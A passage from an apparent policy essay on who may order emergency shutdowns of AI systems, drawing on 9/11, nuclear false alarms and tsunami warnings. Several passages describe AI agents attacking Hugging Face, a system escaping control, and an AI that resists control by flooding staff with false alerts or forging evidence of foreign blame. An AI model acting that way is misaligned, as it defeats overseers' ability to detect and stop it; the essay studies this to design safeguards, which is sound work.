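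What the agreement covers depends on how "involved" and "major" are interpreted. Perimeter had officers in its bunker, so it would arguably satisfy the agreement as Bessent described it. An official who has two minutes to approve a machine's recommendation is also involved. The agreement would not prevent either country from installing automatic halts in its own civilian AI services. It could apply if one country's military wanted to disable a runaway system in the other by cyberattack. A human decision would then be worth the delay, because the other country might see the attack as an act of war.

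### The shoot-down order of 11 September 2001

On the morning of 11 September 2001, the American military had fighters in the air but no usable delegated authority to shoot down an airliner. According to the 9/11 Commission, which investigated the attacks for Congress and the president, officers had understood before that day that only the president or the defence secretary could give such an order.

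| New York time | Event |
|---|---|
| 8:46 and 9:03 | Hijacked aircraft hit the two towers of the World Trade Center |
| 9:37 | A third aircraft hits the Pentagon |
| About 9:45 | A civil aviation manager orders every aircraft over the United States to land |
| 10:03 | The fourth aircraft, United 93, crashes in Pennsylvania after its passengers fight the hijackers |
| 10:07 | The military's north-eastern air defence centre first hears that United 93 was hijacked |
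| 10:10–10:15 | Vice-President Dick Cheney authorises fighters to shoot down an approaching aircraft |
| 10:31 | The order reaches the air defence centre |

Cheney and President George W. Bush said that Bush had given the authority in a call at around 10:00. The commission found no record of that call, but Cheney rang Bush at 10:18 to confirm the order. The order reached the air defence centre at 10:31, but officers there did not pass it to the fighters over Washington because they were unsure how the pilots should carry it out. Those pilots had instructions only to identify aircraft. Another group of fighters, which neither Bush nor Cheney knew about, began taking off from a base near Washington at 10:42 with permission to fire. Their general had received that permission through the Secret Service.

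Delegation would have removed the wait between the first attack and Cheney's order, but it probably would not have saved the people on the ground at the Pentagon. About a minute before the Pentagon was hit, the air defence centre learned that an unidentified aircraft was closing on Washington. It heard about United 93 four minutes after the crash. As with the Medicare portal, the longest delay came before anyone with the power to act knew of the danger. The people who will use delegated authority also need to receive it in a form they have practised. The officers who received the order at 10:31 did not know what to do with it.

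The order to land went much better. Ben Sliney, the manager who gave it, was on his first day in that job, and nobody had given such an order before. About 4,500 aircraft landed safely. Controllers already knew how to bring down an aircraft, and a mistaken order would have stranded passengers rather than killed them. For these reasons, the grounding is a closer parallel to suspending AI agents than the shoot-down order is.

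Within weeks of the September 11 attacks, the Pentagon allowed two Air Force generals to order the shooting down of a threatening airliner if there was no time to reach the president or other senior officials. In 2005, Germany passed a law that let its defence minister give such an order. Its constitutional court struck down that power a year later, ruling that the state may not sacrifice innocent passengers to save others. A legal system might therefore bar all officials from making certain decisions, however urgent.

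### Who could order an AI shutdown today

No major government has a tested procedure for shutting down a dangerous AI system. Each has older or broader powers that it might adapt.

| Place | Power | Who decides | Likely speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Export controls on access to a model | Commerce Department | Fast in June 2026 |
| United States | Cutting mobile service in an area | State security advisers or the Department of Homeland Security | Fast; designed for bomb threats |
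| United Kingdom | Emergency regulations under a 2004 law | The monarch on ministers' advice, or a senior minister if that would take too long | Unknown; ministers did not use it even in the pandemic |
| European Union | Restriction or withdrawal of a general-purpose model under the AI Act | European Commission | Probably weeks |
| China | Temporary limits on communications in a region | Authorities with the approval of the State Council, China's cabinet | Probably hours |

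In June 2026, the US Commerce Department used its export control powers to order Anthropic to suspend access to its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the country, including its own employees. The department cited national security. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called the order unprecedented. LBC quoted the company as saying that to comply it had to "abruptly disable" both models for every customer. Anthropic announced on 12 June that it had done so, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*.

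A single letter was enough because one company controlled access to both models. But the order, which was aimed at foreigners, also cut off Americans because Anthropic could not quickly separate the two groups. An export order is the wrong tool for many AI emergencies. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, they were running on OpenAI's own computers, so stopping foreign customers from using the model would not have stopped the attack.

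The mobile network procedure, written after the London bombings of 2005, is closer to a proper delegation. Officials can ask for service to be shut down in a tunnel or across a whole city, in case a phone is the trigger for a bomb. A federal centre asks set questions to confirm that the request is genuine and necessary, then tells the phone companies. It uses a similar process to restore service. An AI version would also need a known process for restoring service and a way for cloud providers to tell real orders from forged ones.

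The European Commission can fine a developer that refuses its request to restrict or withdraw a model. For other high-risk systems, national authorities may give companies up to 15 working days to correct a fault. Both procedures are better suited to an unsafe product than to a spreading attack.

In July 2009, after deadly riots in Xinjiang, the Chinese government cut the region's internet connection within about a day. The region remained largely offline for about ten months. A measure that officials can impose quickly and call temporary may still last a long time if nobody outside the government can review it.

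In all of these places, the developer or the cloud provider could act sooner than the state because it controls the machines, as AISI did in July. As a simple first step, companies could let the engineer on duty stop any group of agents without asking a manager, and governments could protect her and the company from lawsuits if she acted in good faith.

### Proposals for emergency powers

The Hugging Face attack quickly led two members of the US House, the Democrat Ted Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran, to introduce the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July 2026. It would require developers of the most advanced models to keep the ability to slow, suspend or shut them down. The Department of Homeland Security could order developers to use that ability, in consultation with the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence, according to the Office of Ted Lieu's *House lawmakers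 introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026). A company that defied a shutdown order would face penalties of up to $20 million a day. The bill covers companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue from such a model, Tom's Hardware's *Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill* reports.

Descriptions of the bill differ on when the department could act. Lieu describes a power to act against systems that could cause catastrophic harm, while Tom's Hardware describes one that applies when a deployed model causes it. Under the second reading, the power could be useless in a fast emergency, because officials would have to wait for the catastrophe. Having to consult two other senior officials could also bring back some of the delay, unless the law lets the department act first when it cannot reach them.

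Britain has had the fullest debate. In June, the Labour MP Alex Sobel, with support from Conservative, Plaid Cymru and independent members, proposed "last-resort powers" in *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (Sobel, 2026). The amendment provides for more review than Eisenhower's orders did, but does not fully specify how long the powers would last.

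| Term | Eisenhower's instructions | Sobel's amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Holder | A few senior commanders | The Secretary of State |
| Act | Use of nuclear weapons | Shutdown of a data centre or of AI systems in it |
| Condition | A major attack, and no time or means to reach the president | Reasonable grounds to believe that an AI system has helped compromise a network, with a risk of catastrophe |
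| End | When the commander can reach the president | No fixed limit; the data centre must complete a review before it reopens |
| Review | None by Congress or a court | Report to Parliament within seven days |

The amendment would also require data centres to make preparations that the officers of 2001 lacked: installing the equipment needed to obey an order, keeping a secure line to the minister and holding regular drills. If an operator broke these rules, the minister or a person the minister designated could turn systems off directly, and the operator could ask the High Court for relief, including compensation.

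Its definitions would miss some important cases. They cover only AI systems that a data centre makes available to many people in Britain or to providers of essential services, which seems to leave out an unreleased model that escapes during testing. A network must also already be compromised, so the minister could not act on warning signs alone. The main shutdown power would belong to a minister rather than a duty officer, so someone would still have to reach the minister, even in the middle of the night.

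Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, proposed a similar power in the House of Lords. He called it a "vital safety net" (ITPro, *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*). The government rejected the idea on 11 September. The Cabinet Office said that the UK "cannot simply turn AI off" (Lloyd, 2026, *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’ to stop attack*). It argued that blocking a dangerous model in Britain would do little if the model remained available elsewhere (Slashdot, 2026, *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI*, relaying a BBC report).

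The objection is sound for a model running abroad. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) makes the related technical point that companies can turn off individual servers, but strong AI systems run across many of them. The objection is weaker for a system running in a British data centre, because only Britain could order that shutdown, and it might protect mostly foreigners. In the invented case, B, C and D depend entirely on A having such a power. If every government declines to create one because it would not protect its own citizens from foreign systems, nobody can be protected from any of them. Governments could solve that problem by promising one another to create the power at home.

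A month later, the government had moved some way towards its critics' position. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) concedes that an incident involving AI agents could unfold faster and more widely than the incidents governments are designed to handle. Britain's cyber centre and AISI are now working on how to respond. Smith's *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (2026) reports that the government has also proposed adding its own clause to the bill to let it inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their products. Inspection may reveal a danger earlier, but it does not settle who has the authority to stop it.

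### Is a shutdown reversible?

The best argument for delegating authority over AI shutdowns more freely than authority over nuclear weapons is that a shutdown can be reversed. A duty officer who wrongly suspends payment agents for three hours has cost one company some revenue. The argument is convincing for narrow shutdowns with a short time limit, but less so for larger ones, because restarting the systems may not undo the harm caused by stopping them.

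American grid rules have long let control-room operators order utilities to cut off customers without asking their superiors. Operators in Texas did so in the early hours of 15 February 2021, after a winter storm knocked out power stations and the grid's frequency fell dangerously low. More generators would have started to disconnect if the frequency had stayed below a critical level for nine minutes. Because of the cuts, it stayed there for just over four. The delegation probably saved the state from a blackout lasting weeks. But the utilities could not rotate the cuts as planned, and many homes had no power for days in freezing weather. Texas attributed 246 deaths to the storm, most of them from cold.

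Cutting a communications network also does harm that restoring it cannot undo. When a faulty update disabled the network of the Canadian company Rogers for about a day in July 2022, more than 12 million customers lost service. Debit card payments failed across the country, and many people could not call emergency services.

A data centre falls somewhere between the payment agents and the grid, depending on what else it runs. In the debate recorded in Hansard's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026), the chair of the Commons science committee cited an estimate that Amazon and Microsoft hold 70 to 80 per cent of Britain's public cloud market. Another speaker said that about 55 per cent of central government organisations keep more than 60 per cent of their systems in the cloud. Closing a data centre to stop one AI system could therefore disrupt an unrelated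 tax office or hospital.

It makes sense to match the rank of the decision-maker to the harm that a mistake would do, as Eisenhower did when he gave commanders more freedom over air defence than over attacks on Soviet territory:

| Act | Who might hold the authority | Lapses after |
|---|---|---|
| Suspend one company's agents | Duty officer | 24 hours |
| Disconnect one AI service that others depend on | Head of an agency, with a second official | 12 hours |
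| Close a data centre | Minister, or a named deputy if unreachable | 6 hours |
| Cut a national network or power supply | Head of government, or a successor | As short as possible |

The time limits are illustrative, and they shorten as the harm from each extra hour grows. But an AI system that resists control could recover once a shutdown expires, so the authority must include a quick way to renew the order.

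Preparation can change which acts are safe enough to delegate. Gruetzemacher argues that officials will be more willing to authorise a drastic shutdown if they know that food supplies, medicines and backup power can withstand it. He also thinks that a credible threat of such a shutdown would make an AI system that is considering escape from control less likely to try. The first claim is plausible for any emergency service. The second assumes that the system would reason about human preparations and be deterred by them. Nobody can yet test that assumption at the scale he has in mind.

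### Effects in other countries

A shutdown may mainly harm people whose government had no say in it. NEPIC's *Kill switches in artificial intelligence* criticizes the American order of June 2026 for cutting off British users without warning. If a British hospital had been using one of the affected models to schedule operations, the American official who signed the order would have had no duty to consider the hospital. Gruetzemacher observes that containing a system that has spread across borders will require either coordination or violating other countries' sovereignty.

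Consulting every affected government first would bring back the delay that delegation is meant to remove. American nuclear planners faced a similar problem. In 1958, John Foster Dulles, the secretary of state, worried that allies would learn of Eisenhower's instructions and restrict the use of American weapons on their soil, or even expel American forces. The administration therefore kept the instructions secret. By 1968, the commanders' instructions came with a separate list of the countries that hosted American nuclear weapons or had agreements with Washington to consult on their use.

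An official with authority over AI systems could carry a similar list, showing which countries rely on each major service, whom to call there and what the US, British or Chinese government has promised them. Laws would have to permit those calls. The British government's October proposals would restrict international information sharing to partners in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the Five Eyes intelligence alliance, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. A British official who closed a data centre serving Indian banks might then need a separate legal basis to tell India why.

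In the invented case, A's duty officer could cut off the agents first and call B, C and D in the next ten minutes, so the calls would take no time from the response window. If B then reported that its hospitals paid their suppliers through the same agents, the officer could reconnect those accounts and keep the rest off.

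## Acting on warning and the risk of false alarms

An officer authorized to cut off AI agents before calling anyone might do so because of a false warning. Nuclear planners have faced the same risk with far more at stake. If their screens show incoming missiles, they can act at once or wait for proof that may come too late.

*Launch on warning* means firing nuclear weapons after sensors report an attack and before any warhead has landed. American officials often call this "launch under attack", but Soviet planners used a similar term for firing after the first explosions, while other warheads were still on their way. *Pre-emption* means firing because an attack is expected but has not yet begun, and *retaliation after impact* means waiting for the explosions. A government that waits can hardly be mistaken about the attack, but it may lose its missiles, its communications and its leaders.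 Launching on warning lets it fire its missiles before they are destroyed, but the decision then relies entirely on its sensors.

### Thirty minutes

A land-based missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between Russia and the United States, according to *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), a report by two American senators. Satellites detect the heat of the rocket motors soon after launch, and radars then track the missiles. *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (National Security Archive, 2012) puts the warning time at 25 to 30 minutes for the satellites and about 15 minutes for the older radars in the far north. Radar confirmation would therefore arrive about halfway through the flight.

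In the remaining quarter of an hour, officers would have to assess the data and reach the president for a decision. Crews would then have to receive the order, verify it and fire before the first warheads landed. Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, understood that the president would have between three and seven minutes to decide.

A missile from a submarine near the coast leaves even less time. In October 1979, a warning system wrongly reported such a missile off Oregon, and the Pentagon telephoned William Odom, Brzezinski's military assistant. The National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom’s “Chilling” Four A.M. Phone Call* quotes him as wondering "how to use the remaining four or five minutes".

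### Four false alarms

| Alarm | Cause | How long it lasted | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 9 November 1979 | Test data simulating a Soviet attack reached live screens | 6 to 8 minutes | Satellites and radars detected no missiles |
| United States, 3 June 1980 | A faulty chip put false numbers into a routine message | 33 minutes | Sensors detected nothing, and command posts saw different numbers |
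| Soviet Union, 26 September 1983 | Satellites mistook sunlight reflected from clouds for missile launches | Minutes | The duty officer reported a false alarm, and no confirmation came |
| Russia, 25 January 1995 | A research rocket launched from Norway resembled a submarine missile | Less than half an hour | Officers saw that the rocket was not heading for Russia |

The two American alarms passed through NORAD, the joint American and Canadian command that watches for missiles. In the first, officers at other command posts noticed within a minute that the attack on the screens did not match the sensor data, according to a memo from Defence Secretary Harold Brown to President Carter, forwarded in Odom (1979), *NORAD False Alarm*. Brown wrote that officials had judged the warning false in less than six minutes. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* puts it at eight minutes.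 Ten fighters took off, as did the aircraft from which a president would command a nuclear war, without Carter on board.

Investigators never confirmed the common explanation for this alarm, that somebody loaded a training tape by mistake. Hartinger (1980), NORAD's commander, wrote that months of testing had failed to reproduce the fault, which might have been human error, computer error or both. Later accounts of the response also differ from the records. Kimball (2019) writes that American bombers and missiles went on full alert, but Brown told Carter that nobody had raised the alert level of any nuclear force. Brown had a motive to reassure the president, but he wrote within two weeks of the alarm and had the reports in front of him.

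The most dramatic part of the story comes from a 1996 memoir by Robert Gates, later defence secretary, who recounted what Brzezinski had told him. Odom woke Brzezinski at three in the morning to report 250 Soviet missiles, then called back to say there were 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute from telephoning Carter when Odom called again to say it was a false alarm. Gates blamed an exercise tape, which points to November 1979, and the National Security Archive used that date in 2012. Kimball puts the call in June 1980, although IPS's *Nuclear False Warnings & the Risk of Catastrophe* (2019), an earlier version of the same article, puts it in November. June seems more likely, because that alarm began at 2:26 a.m. in Washington and lasted long enough for three calls. The call itself is plausible, but the details are not reliable.

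The alarm of 3 June 1980 is the best documented of the four. NORAD constantly sent a message to the other command posts to test the lines. The message had the same format as a real warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. A faulty chip turned some of the zeros into twos. Screens at the Strategic Air Command, which controlled the bombers, showed two missiles and, 18 seconds later, 200. Within about two minutes, crews were on their way to their aircraft to start the engines. *False Missile Alert* (U.S. Department of Defense, 1980) describes another display that showed 220 missiles, all of which had already landed.

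Officers at every post concluded within minutes that the data were false, yet the response continued. The Pentagon's duty officer called a higher-level conference, which Hart and Goldwater describe as a way to end the incident, but the conference prompted a command aircraft in the Pacific to take off. When NORAD ran the same equipment again three days later to find the fault, the false missiles reappeared and the bomber crews started their engines a second time.

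*Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023), by the arms control researcher Pavel Podvig, reconstructs these minutes and finds no good reason for the higher-level conference. The officers had checklists for an attack but none for a display they didn't trust. Podvig concludes that a person in the loop guarantees little if that person follows a procedure designed for a surprise attack.

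The best-known false alarm is known mainly from the testimony of one man, Stanislav Petrov. In the early hours of 26 September 1983, he was the officer in charge of a bunker near Moscow that monitored the Soviet warning satellites, according to *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000). The satellites indicated that five American missiles had been launched. Petrov reasoned that the United States would not start a nuclear war with only five, and told his superiors that the alarm was false.

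There is no reason to doubt Petrov's account, but it does not show that he prevented a war. At least three levels of command stood between him and a decision to retaliate, and Soviet forces planned to wait for explosions on Soviet soil before firing. Brookings' *How unchecked AI could trigger a nuclear war* suggests that an AI system trained on the doctrine of the time might have recommended retaliation. This assumes that Soviet doctrine called for an immediate response to any incoming attack, which it probably did not. Petrov deserves credit mainly for questioning a system whose designers were proud that a computer, not a person, made the assessment.

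The Norwegian rocket scare resulted from a failure of notification. On 21 December 1994, the scientists planning the launch asked Norway's foreign ministry to tell neighbouring countries that it would take place between 15 January and 10 February. According to the Nuclear Museum, the warning never reached the Russian radar crews, probably because of a bureaucratic error. After the launch, President Boris Yeltsin's "nuclear briefcase", which he would have used to authorise a nuclear strike, was activated. Peter Pry, a former CIA official, called this the most dangerous moment of the missile age.

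Russian specialists play down the incident. In BBC's *'Somebody perhaps decided to test us'* (2026), Podvig rates it three out of ten and suggests that officials may have staged the briefcase scene for Yeltsin the next day. Vladimir Dvorkin, a nuclear expert, saw no danger. Russia Matters' *This Week in History* (2020) finds, from several sources, that officials in Moscow quickly realised the mistake.

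### Why most alarms are false

Even a very reliable sensor produces mostly false alarms if the event it looks for is rare enough. Bayes' rule gives the probability that an attack, *A*, is real after a warning, *W*:

P(A | W) = P(W | A) × P(A) / [P(W | A) × P(A) + P(W | no A) × P(no A)]

In words, it divides the true warnings by all warnings, true and false.

Hart and Goldwater give a count of false alarms. In the 18 months to June 1980, American officers held 3,703 routine conferences about sensor readings and another 147 about possible threats to North America. Four alarms, or about three a year, were serious enough to go on to a threat assessment conference, which brought in the most senior officers. One of the four concerned a real Soviet training launch, but none was an attack.

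Suppose that a real attack would happen once in 1,000 years, that a warning system would detect it 99 per cent of the time, and that the system gives a serious false alarm about three times a year, or on 0.8 per cent of days. The system is then right at least 99 per cent of the time, whether or not there is an attack. But over 1,000 years it would produce about 3,000 false alarms and at most one true one, so the chance that any given alarm is real is about 1 in 3,000.

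But if officials in a crisis think there is a 1 per cent chance of an attack that day, the same alarm has a 55 per cent chance of being real. A faulty chip is therefore most dangerous when relations are already bad. The political scientist Scott Sagan similarly criticised official confidence after 1980, arguing that officers might have gone further if the false alarms had coincided with Soviet missile tests or serious tension.

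Now suppose that a second sensor using a different principle, such as radar, also detects 99 per cent of attacks and wrongly confirms one in 1,000 of the first sensor's false alarms.

| Evidence | Chance of a real attack, ordinary day | Chance of a real attack, crisis day |
|---|---|---|
| First sensor alone | 0.03% | 55% |
| Second sensor confirms | 25% | 99.9% |
| Second sensor detects nothing | Less than 0.001% | 1.2% |

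The last row describes what happened in 1979 and 1980, when officers could tell that their screens were wrong because the satellites and radars had detected no missiles. The benefit depends on the sensors being independent. In June 1980, screens at several command posts showed missiles, but these reports could not confirm one another because they had all passed through the same faulty equipment.

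### When to act

A probability alone does not settle the decision, because the two possible mistakes have different costs. Let *p* be the chance that the attack is real, *L* the extra loss from waiting if it is, and *M* the loss from acting if it is not. Acting makes sense only if the expected cost of waiting is greater than the expected cost of acting wrongly:

p × L > (1 − p) × M

This is the same as p > M / (L + M). For a missile launch, *M* is the harm from a nuclear war that nobody intended. *L* is smaller than it may seem, because the attack would kill millions of people whether or not the victim launched early. Waiting adds only the loss of the missiles and commanders that the attack destroys, and any harm those missiles might have prevented. If *M* is 20 times *L*, the president should launch only if the attack is more than 95 per cent likely to be real. In the table, only a confirmed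 alarm during a crisis meets that threshold.

The rule can also be used to value time. Suppose the second sensor needs ten more minutes on the crisis day. If *L* is 1 and *M* is 20, launching at once has an expected loss of 9, because there is a 45 per cent chance of starting a war by mistake. Never launching has an expected loss of 0.55. Waiting ten minutes and then following the second sensor reduces the expected loss to about 0.015. The ten minutes are therefore worth nearly 9 to a president who would otherwise launch and about 0.5 to one who would otherwise do nothing. They are worth nothing if the missiles will be gone before the sensor reports.

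Governments can gain such minutes by preparing before a crisis. After the June alarm, Odom argued in *Missile Attack Warning System Deficiencies* for command systems that could survive a large attack, so that a president could respond when he chose and not within NORAD's "five or ten minutes". Such systems would reduce *L* in the formula. If *L* fell to a tenth of its value, the required probability would rise from 95 to 99.5 per cent.

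### How likely is a war by mistake?

Barrett's *False Alarms, True Dangers?* defines inadvertent nuclear war between the United States and Russia as war that begins when one country mistakes an event, such as an exercise or a malfunction, for an attack or a provocation. Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013) tried to calculate the probability of such a war in *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War*. They treated false alarms as random events that occur at some average rate, then multiplied that rate by the chance that an alarm passes each further stage, up to a leader's decision to launch.

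The estimates range from about 0.001 to 7 per cent a year, or from once in 100,000 years to once in 14 years, depending on the assumptions. One important assumption is whether leaders might launch on a false alarm in calm times or only during a crisis.

The range is so wide because the later stages have hardly any data. In the 18 months Hart and Goldwater covered, 147 possible threats led to four threat assessment conferences. None led to a missile attack conference, the final stage, which includes the president. Four conferences without an escalation are too few to rule out, with 95 per cent confidence, a one-in-two chance that any given conference will escalate. There is also no record of what a president would do after being told that missiles were coming. *Nuclear war as a global catastrophic risk* describes estimates of the likelihood of nuclear war as largely intuitive and finds that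 they range from zero to certainty.

The model is more useful for comparing remedies. IEET reports that the calculated risk fell when missile submarines stayed farther from the other country's coast, which gives its leaders more time, or when alert levels were lowered for part of the year. Either remedy might still increase the risk of a deliberate attack, which the model leaves out.

### The case for keeping the option

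Governments keep launch on warning mainly for deterrence. An enemy has little reason to target land-based missiles if it believes they will launch before its warheads arrive. Promising to wait would make a first strike on them more attractive. Keeping the ability to launch on warning does not commit a president to using it.

Defenders of the option can also cite Hart and Goldwater, who concluded that the June 1980 alarms had in no way brought the United States close to nuclear war, since people had evaluated the data correctly and prevented any irrevocable step. An opinion article on Warrior Maven calls claims of a near miss greatly exaggerated, because no missile attack conference had ever taken place. Both arguments are fair about June 1980, but they are less relevant to an alarm during a real crisis, when the same evidence would have looked much more convincing. The deterrence argument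 is also weaker for a country with missile submarines at sea, because an enemy cannot easily destroy them and the country can wait for proof before responding.

The United States keeps about 400 land-based missiles ready to fire within minutes. According to its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the country could launch during an attack but did not rely on doing so. Russia's published doctrine permits nuclear use after reliable information that ballistic missiles are heading for Russia or its allies. A revision in November 2024 added mass launches of aircraft, cruise missiles or drones that cross Russia's border. Russia also inherited Perimeter, a Soviet retaliation system meant to let leaders wait before ordering a launch.

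China promises never to use nuclear weapons first and for decades stored most of its warheads separately from its missiles. The Pentagon's annual reports describe a shift towards an "early warning counterstrike" posture, with new satellites, radars and missile silos. China has not confirmed this. It could adopt launch on warning without formally breaking its promise, since it would be responding to what it believed was another country's first strike.

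### The outages of November 2026

A week of computer failures in November 2026 shows how a false alarm about AI might begin. On 11 November, an outage at Microsoft disrupted email and other office software around the world. By 17 November, systems had also failed at JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the National Security Agency, and a communications fault at the Federal Aviation Administration had grounded aircraft for hours. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) describes the conspiracy theories that followed on social media. The Trump administration said there was "zero" indication that the outages were linked or caused by criminals or other hostile actors.

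The suspicion had some basis, because agents had attacked Hugging Face four months earlier and an AI system attacking many organisations might produce this pattern. But coincidence can produce it too. Suppose that 100 organisations are prominent enough for an outage to make national news, and that each has one every two years, which averages about one a week in total. If the outages are independent, five or more will fall in the same week about once every five years.

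Suppose also that an AI attack causes a cluster like this once in 50 years. There would then be about ten coincidental clusters for every attack, so an official who saw five failures in a week and knew nothing else should put the chance of an AI attack at about one in ten. These rates are invented, and real ones might be quite different because outages are not fully independent. For example, AI tools have been finding security flaws so quickly that companies and agencies are all hurrying to install fixes, and Grantham-Philips and colleagues note that the hurry can itself cause faults. AI can therefore make a cluster of failures more likely without an attack.

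If an official thinks there is a one in ten chance of an attack, the decision rule justifies some actions but not others. Asking the affected companies for their logs does very little harm compared with the harm it might prevent. If the ratio is 1 to 20, a 5 per cent chance is enough to justify it. Ordering the largest AI companies to shut down their models might do as much harm as the feared attack, so it would need a chance above 50 per cent. It would also have taken away tools that engineers were using to find and repair the faults. A cyberattack on a suspected foreign culprit would have created a new and real emergency.

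Hackers also breached an unclassified CIA system that month, and Grantham-Philips and colleagues list the breach alongside the outages. A real intrusion among several accidents makes the accidents look deliberate. People may also dismiss a real intrusion after a run of accidents. Brown worried about this second mistake in 1980, when he told Carter he was determined that repeated false alarms should not cause officers to ignore a real one. Tsunami forecasters also worry that false alarms will lead people to ignore real warnings.

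### Where the comparison with missiles fails

AI emergencies usually leave more time to respond than a missile attack does. The banks in the hypothetical payments case had 18 hours, so engineers could have spent ten minutes, or even two hours, checking a second source. A government that copied the pace of launch on warning would often hurry for no reason. The exceptions are self-spreading code and the fastest interactions between agents, where an automatic halt would work better than a rushed decision by an official.

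In other respects, AI warnings are harder to judge. The American military could count its false alarms because it owned the sensors and kept records of the conferences. Nobody has a comparable count for AI, so officials do not know whether a worrying alert from a developer's monitoring is the first that year or the thousandth. The two main types of missile sensor also work independently, because one detects heat and the other detects solid objects. But AI warnings often come from the developer's own logs, so if a government asks a second office of the same company to confirm a warning, that office may rely on the same faulty data.

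A second source would have to collect its data separately. The developer's logs show what an agent tried to do, the cloud provider's records show how much computing power it used, and the victim's network shows what arrived. An alarm that appears in all three is much more credible than one that appears only in the developer's logs. If the second source is an AI monitor, it should not be a copy of the model it monitors, because both could make the same mistake. Podvig raises a related difficulty for nuclear command. In 1980, an officer who doubted what the screen showed could call NORAD, but if an AI system had produced the assessment, the people at NORAD might not have known how it reached its answer either.

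An AI system that resisted control could also deliberately create false alarms. Hart and Goldwater asked whether officers could handle a real attack if misleading data came first. A capable system could set off dozens of harmless alerts until staff stopped responding, or forge evidence that another country was responsible. This is a reason not to let any single alert trigger a drastic response, however convincing it looks.

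### Starting the engines

In June 1980, the bomber crews started their engines but stayed on the ground. This made their aircraft harder to destroy if the attack was real and did little harm if it was not, and Hart and Goldwater defended the step as prudent. Launching a missile is different because nobody can recall it. Responses to an AI emergency can also be sorted by whether they can be reversed.

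| Response | Can it be undone? | Evidence that might justify it |
|---|---|---|
| Save the logs, call the developer and watch more closely | There is nothing to undo | Any plausible alarm |
| Pause one company's agents or block outgoing data for an hour | Mostly | One reliable source |
| Close a data centre that also serves hospitals | Only in part | Two independent sources, or one if people are already being harmed |
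| Publicly accuse another government | Rarely in full | Agreement between separate investigations |
| Attack computers in another country | No | Near certainty about both the danger and its location |

Erasing a dangerous model belongs near the bottom of the table because it destroys the evidence of what the model did and does nothing about copies elsewhere. Disconnecting the computers and keeping the model's files offline stops the same activity, and the model can still be erased later.

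Under the Arcadia Impact criteria, officials should act on the worst level of harm consistent with the first reports. That is sensible for the first two rows, where a mistaken action does little harm. For the last two, the same rule would make uncertainty a reason to take an irreversible step.

Even a reversible step can cause trouble if another country misunderstands it. After the 1980 alarms, reporters asked whether Soviet officers might notice the American alert and raise their own. An American official could only hope that Soviet safeguards were as good. Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, had already written to Carter that the 1979 error was "fraught with a tremendous danger". If country B abruptly disconnected its banks from every AI service in country A, officials in A might wonder whether B was preparing an attack. B would need to tell them at once what it had done and why.

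The Pentagon's repairs in 1980 were modest. NORAD changed its test message so that it no longer looked like a warning, and installed a display of what it was sending to the other command posts. The Strategic Air Command told its duty officer that, under most conditions, he should compare NORAD's data with the direct feed from the sensors before sending crews to their aircraft. An official with the power to pause AI agents could similarly check the developer's alert against the cloud provider's records before pausing them. If the official had both at hand, the comparison might take a few minutes.

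## Automated alerts across borders and the tsunami model

An official who doubts a developer's alert needs a second source of data, independent of the developer. Governments around the Pacific have shared a warning system that does this for tsunamis since 1965. It issues *automated alerts*. These are warnings that a machine sends, or that staff send under fixed rules, as soon as a measurement crosses a threshold. Nobody consults the receiving governments first, so an alert can cross borders within minutes.

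A tsunami crosses the deep ocean about as fast as an airliner. It can reach the nearest coast within 20 minutes and the far side of the Pacific after most of a day. A warning that comes too late for one country can still give another country hours to clear its beaches.

### From the earthquake to the evacuation order

The Pacific Tsunami Warning Center in Hawaii, which the United States runs for the whole region, sends the alerts. *PTWC Enhanced Products* (Kong and Wang, 2025), a training course for national officials, gives the timetable for the first message. UNESCO's *User's Guide for the Pacific Tsunami Warning Center Enhanced Products* (2014) covers the later steps.

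1. Within three minutes, vibrations reach the nearest of more than 700 seismic stations and set off an alarm at the centre.
2. Within six minutes, duty staff have a first estimate of the earthquake's location, depth and magnitude.
3. After five to eight minutes, they send a first message to every country in the system.
4. After about 25 minutes, a slower analysis shows how the fault moved. A computer model uses this to forecast wave heights, which the centre sends out at about 40 minutes.
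5. Over the next two hours, staff compare the forecast with readings from sea-level gauges and correct it.

The content of the first message follows from a table. For earthquakes under the sea and less than 100 kilometres deep, the 2014 guide gives these thresholds:

| Magnitude | First message |
|---|---|
| 6.5–7.0 | No tsunami threat |
| 7.1–7.5 | Possible threat to coasts within 300 km |
| 7.6–7.8 | Possible threat to coasts within 1,000 km |
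| 7.9 or more | Possible threat to coasts the waves could reach within three hours |

Staff can deviate from the table for scientific reasons. The first message leaves out wave heights because an error of 0.2 in the magnitude changes the forecast height by a factor of two.

Each country then applies its own table. In the version Kong and Wang teach, a forecast wave of at least one metre means evacuating if it is less than three hours away and preparing to evacuate if it is three to six hours away. For a wave of between 0.3 and one metre, officials clear only beaches, harbours and low-lying areas. The three-hour limit comes from Hawaii, whose emergency agency needed that long to evacuate all its coasts safely. The table therefore accounts for the time needed to respond, and a country that needs five hours can change the limit.

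### The centre reports and the state decides

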